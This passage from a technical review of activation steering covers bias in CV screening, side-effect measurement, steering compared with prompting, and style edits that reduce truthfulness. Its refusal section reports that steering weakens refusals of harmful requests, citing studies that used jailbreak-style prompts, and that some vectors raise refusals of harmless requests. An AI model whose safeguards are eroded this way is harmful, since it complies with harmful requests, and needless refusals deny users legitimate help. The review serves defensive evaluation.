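Candidates' positions along such directions differed by race and gender, although hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. A threshold could explain this. Suppose a model places women at 5.5 on average and equally qualified men at 6.0, and recommends everyone above 5. Nearly everyone gets an interview, so the hiring rates don't show the gap. If a stricter prompt raises the threshold to 5.8, the average woman no longer passes, though the average man still does. This would fit the finding that gaps reappeared when employers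 asked for the top 10%, but no study has tested the connection.

The expertise direction does not fully predict a model's decisions about CVs. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, and Fuentes and Mueller found that this model relied more on qualities such as teamwork. They then built a second direction from CVs that matched or did not match a job, and it separated accepted from rejected candidates much better. A difference along a direction deserves attention if steering along it changes the decision and candidates' positions on it also match the decisions the model actually makes.

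Karvonen and Marks tried to use such internal signs as an early warning of bias. Models whose answers to simple prompts depended more on race and gender features seemed to show larger demographic gaps on realistic prompts. But they had too few models to be confident, and the method did not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail. For now, a developer has to vary the prompt, including how selective it is, to find out whether a hidden difference can affect the decision.

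### When a model should know about a person's group

Some tasks require demographic information, so it should not be erased everywhere. A translation system needs the gender of "the doctor" when the target language marks it, and a medical assistant needs to take into account that a patient may be pregnant. Shan and Mueller add that aggressive removal could stop a model from recognising minority names in translation or search. Weaker representation of demographic information can even increase bias. According to Paraschou and colleagues, Lihao Sun and others found in 2025 that an alignment-trained version of Llama 3 70B often failed to represent race in its early layers when the context was ambiguous, which probably kept its safeguards against racial bias from taking effect.

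Fairness to disabled people may require treating them differently. Wang and colleagues point out that US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation, while the norms for race and gender centre on equal treatment. If a blind applicant asks for an interview task that works with a screen reader, a system that has removed every sign of disability cannot arrange it.

One argument against selective removal is that developers must know in advance which uses of the information are harmful, and the evidence so far suggests that they don't know this well enough. Features that carried a racial stereotype in one prompt format were the wrong ones to remove in another, and instructions that worked on short prompts failed once the prompt described a company. When gender should never affect a decision, making information about it unavailable protects against uses that nobody thought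 to test.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different requests. An edit applied at inference time can be switched on when the model scores a CV and off when it translates a letter or answers a medical question. The employer can keep demographic data and requests for accommodation in a separate record that the scoring model never receives. The employer also needs this record to check the edit, because comparing interview rates for men and women requires knowing which applicants are men and which are women. A permanent change to the weights cannot be switched off for other tasks, so it suits a model that only screens CVs better than it suits a general assistant.

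## Checking side effects and reliability on new inputs

An edit can meet its target and still be unsafe to use. The edited model may insult people less on average but more in some conversations, or treat men and women alike but get more facts wrong. A developer therefore needs to test the edit on inputs that weren't used to build it, and to measure behaviour it wasn't meant to change.

### When a good average hides failures

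Suppose a firm uses a model to rewrite customers' messages politely and steers it away from toxicity. The firm tests the steering on 100 messages, 25 on each of four topics, and scores the rewrites from 0 to 1. For simplicity, all messages on a topic get the same scores.

| Topic | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Broken goods | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
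| Wrong bills | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Threats by a courier | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The slope is the change in toxicity per unit of strength, taken from the best-fitting line:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where α is the strength, ᾱ the average strength and s the score. For late parcels, this is (−1 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.20)/2 = −0.20.

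Average toxicity falls by almost half, but it doubles for a quarter of the messages. A significance test on the average would not reveal this increase, because the mean slope is about 8.5 standard errors below zero. The average also depends on the mix of topics. If more than 62.5% of next month's messages are about couriers, the same edit will raise average toxicity.

Braun's experiments showed that such failures are common. But a model's output also varies from run to run, so even an edit with no effect would seem to make about half the messages worse. To allow for this, the firm can run the unedited model twice on the same messages and count how many scores rise by chance.

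### A test plan

The developer should decide before the tests how much loss would be acceptable on each measure. The plan could then run as follows:

1. Run the edited and unedited models on the same inputs, several times each, at four or five strengths. Report the average, the share of inputs that got worse and the results for each topic.
2. Repeat this with topics, prompt formats and languages that the developer did not use to build the edit.
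3. Test general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness.
4. Measure other biases, since reducing one can increase another, and check refusals of both harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming.
5. Read a sample of outputs to catch meaningless text.
6. Compare the edit with a random vector of the same length and with a prompt that asks for the same change.

These tests need many questions. With 20 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is still about 1.4 points. Asking both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

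### How often steering changes something else

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours, such as empathy, initiative and the use of analogies. They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and steered three models at five strengths on 96 prompts, sampling four outputs per prompt at each strength. Another language model scored every output for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then calculated a slope for each prompt, as in the example above, and averaged the slopes. They counted side effects only for vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

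| | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that changed their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of possible side effects that were significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |

The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few on Gemma-3 4B were close to or above one point. For example, steering that model to explain policies clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09. In a small control test, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model in a random direction does not explain the side effects.

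A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make the model either explain more and take more initiative, or become terser. An edit meant to make replies politer could easily have the same effect, so the developer should check whether the replies still contain the explanations customers need. Counting words is not enough, because length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

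These counts may still be too low. Ong and colleagues averaged over prompts and treated non-significant results as zero, so they would miss an edit that made the model more empathetic on half the prompts and less empathetic on the other half. They also had only 16 prompts of each kind, and differences between kinds of prompt were hard to reproduce. A developer who wants to know how an edit affects replies to angry customers will need more than 16 angry messages.

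The scores are also uncertain. A second language model mostly agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated outputs for 15 behaviours, the ratings met the agreement threshold set in advance for only four.

### Forecasting side effects

Comparing the directions of two steering vectors, a common shortcut, cannot in general predict whether steering along one will affect the other's behaviour, because similarity is the same both ways and side effects often are not. On Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

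Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses a different vector for each role. The steering vector **v**ᵢ represents the behaviour the developer changes, and the weights of a linear probe, **r**ⱼ, represent the one that might change as a result. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary text, estimates how a change at the steered layer carries through to the layer that the probe reads. The forecast is

predicted effect of i on j = (W**v**ᵢ) · **r**ⱼ.

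Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, thoroughness has **v** = (1, 0) and **r** = (1, −1), and admitting uncertainty has **v** = (0, 1) and **r** = (1, 1). The predicted effect of thoroughness on admitting uncertainty is (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, and the predicted effect of admitting uncertainty on thoroughness is (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their similarity would predict no effect in either direction.

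The method needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered outputs, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full measurement. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be strongest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its rankings of side effects correlated with the measured rankings at only 0.27 to 0.39, and these results exclude behaviours that the probes could not detect well. A list of the behaviours that usually change most was better at finding the largest effects, but making such a list requires measurements from earlier edits.

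Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which seems too strong for these results. The forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests, because at least one in five of its strongest predictions is in the wrong direction.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods of making Gemma-2 2B and 9B bring a given concept into their answers, testing most methods on 500 concepts. The researchers measured eleven side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of bias score, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests. They scaled each measure to its possible range and averaged the losses.

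Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written for it also caused more side effects. A-PSR, one of the strongest, learns a vector at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised the concept score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but scores on the side-effect measures fell by an average of 11% and 12% of each measure's range. Methods that trained their vectors usually had better trade-offs than those that calculated them directly, such as the mean difference.

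Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the eleven side effects. In over 99.8% of these, no method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When the weightings concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one, so a developer who cares about only one or two side effects might find a steering method that does better than prompting. The methods also ranked differently depending on the measure. On the larger model, the ranking for false refusals correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the others, so good scores for knowledge and fluency do not show that a model still answers harmless requests.

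The next table shows results for Gemma-2 2B on prompts in English, the language the researchers used to choose the strengths, and in four other languages. All figures are changes on scales from 0 to 2. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Concept gain: English | Other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Other languages | Loss of fluency: English | Other languages |
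|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The mean difference expressed the concept equally well in the new languages, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. A developer who checked only the concept would think the edit had transferred perfectly. Relevance fell further in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods, and fluency for 9. The row for full fine-tuning is the least certain because it covers only 13 concepts, while the others cover 50.

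Adding a concept is very different from removing a bias. The training examples and prompts told the models to mention the concept even if it didn't fit the question, so the task itself required some loss of relevance. Prompting is also well suited to getting a model to mention something, but it may be much worse at stopping an influence that the model does not mention in its reasoning. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, editing the representations removed most of the bias that remained despite instructions.

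For toxicity, Duan and colleagues found that self-examination worked about as well as editing the weights, so a developer should start with a prompt and edit the representation only if the prompt fails the tests.

### When a new style makes answers less true

Changing how a model writes can also change what it claims. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen1.5 14B Chat towards the language of Shakespeare and of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a Chinese translation of it. With plain mean-difference steering towards the novel's style, 29% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 68% when no directions were edited.

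The researchers trained probes on each attention head to find the heads that best distinguished the style and those that best distinguished true from false answers. Some heads were in both groups. In these heads, the style and truth directions overlapped more than in other heads, so moving the representation along one also moved it along the other.

StyliTruth adds a truth vector as well as a style vector. For the shared heads, it finds a style subspace by applying SVD to paired examples. It then removes that subspace from the differences between true and false answers and applies SVD to what remains, which gives a truth subspace at right angles to the style subspace. It sets the strength of each vector according to how far the current token is from the average stylised or truthful example.

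In two dimensions, let the style direction be (1, 0) and the truth direction (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of style moves the representation to (5, 0), which is −3 along the truth direction. Adding 3 units of truth moves it to (3.2, 2.4), which restores truth to 0 but reduces style from 5 to 3.2. StyliTruth removes the style component from the truth direction, leaving the direction (0, 1). Adding 3.75 units along this direction gives (5, 3.75), which restores truth to 0 and keeps all 5 units of style.

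The style vector still lowers truthfulness when the subspaces are separate, but the separation lets the truth vector restore it without weakening the style. In the results below, the style score is the strength of the style multiplied by measures of preserved meaning and fluency. DRESS is an earlier method that also edits a style subspace.

| Method | Chinese novel: truthful and informative | Style score | Shakespeare: truthful and informative | Style score |
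|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29% | 0.100 | 14% | 0.121 |
| DRESS | 31% | 0.105 | 33% | 0.204 |
| StyliTruth | 50% | 0.155 | 39% | 0.219 |

Separating the subspaces clearly helped in the Chinese test, where only 32% of answers were both truthful and informative without it. Adjusting the strength for each token helped even more, since a constant strength reduced that share to 20%. But StyliTruth still scored 18 points lower than the model with no directions edited.

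The evidence for the Shakespeare style is weaker. Nearly all the reported shares are multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test had only 72 questions. If so, the difference between StyliTruth and DRESS was four answers. The researchers also took their truth directions from TruthfulQA, so the results don't show whether the method protects other kinds of facts. One of the answers they present as a success falsely claims, in Shakespearean English, that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat.

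Shen and colleagues also argue that removing the style subspace loses very little information about truth. They estimate the loss as K/d, where K is the number of style directions and d is the length of the vector. But each attention head in this model outputs a vector of only 128 numbers, and their best setting used 64 style directions, so by their formula the loss in the shared heads is about half. Removing this many directions to protect the style may therefore have weakened the truth vector.

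### Effects on refusals

Steering for a trait unrelated to safety can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found this in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering made the models more or less likely to comply. For two traits they examined more closely, the vector that strengthened refusals also made models reject more harmless requests, and the one that weakened refusals made them reject fewer.

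In five of the six models, the effect was closely related to the steering vector's overlap with a refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found at most a weak relationship on Gemma-3 4B, and warn that a small overlap does not show that an edit is safe. The results may differ because Li and colleagues used requests designed to get past refusals, while Ong and colleagues averaged over many kinds of conversation. Either way, the developer should measure refusals directly. Subtracting the refusal direction from the steering vectors reduced the changes by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models.

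Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by projecting a learned direction out of the steering vector. They trained this direction to restore refusals of harmful requests as much as possible while keeping the intended effect about the same and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. On two Qwen models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell below the unsteered model's, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was within a percentage point of the unsteered rate. The intended effect averaged between 88% and 113% of its original size.

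Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part of the vector as separable, but separating it depends on the training constraints. In one test on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals increased them by 13 points, and dropping both constraints increased them by 50. Removing more directions brought no clear benefit. The main results cover three traits that the researchers chose because steering changed them reliably, so removing part of a weaker vector might leave too little of its steering effect.

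*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the layer being steered rather than the steering vector. Its method, supervised transcoder replacement, replaces one feed-forward network with a transcoder, a wider network that does the same job using few active features at a time. Training aims to make steering strengthen the target trait without changing responses to harmful requests, and to preserve the model's original behavior when steering is off. The developer then freezes the new layer and finds a steering vector for it with an existing method.

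With a trained steering vector for willingness to accept correction, Gemma-3 4B complied with 42.5% of harmful requests from test sets not used in training. With the replacement layer, it complied with 14.4%, close to the unsteered model's 11.4%, and its target score barely changed. On Gemma-3 12B, compliance fell from 35.0% to 12.9%. The size of the reduction varied by method, and one method showed no clear reduction on Llama 3.1 8B.

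However, the new layer has some effect even without steering. On Gemma-3 12B, it alone raised the target score from 73.2% to 78.2%, almost half of the total gain with the trained vector. Yu and colleagues also tested only one target trait and one protected behaviour, whereas Ong and colleagues found dozens of side effects per vector. Both remedies protect only what the developer includes in training. COAST, which limits changes along heavily used directions, doesn't need a list of behaviours to protect, but its protection is less specific.

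### Using an edit in a product

Steering requires access to a model's activations, and a permanent edit requires access to its weights, so a firm that uses a commercial model through a text-only interface can't do either. It would have to run an open model itself or rely on the provider to make the edit. Supervised transcoder replacement also requires training a new layer inside the model.

All six side-effect studies used open models and benchmark prompts, and none describes an edit in a product with real users. A developer should therefore introduce such an edit gradually. For the first weeks, it could run the model with and without the edit on a sample of real messages, send customers only the unedited output, and have staff compare the two. After that, it should keep a way to switch the edit off, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the edit's strength. If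 it changes the model, it also needs a new vector, because the old one was fitted to the previous model's representations.
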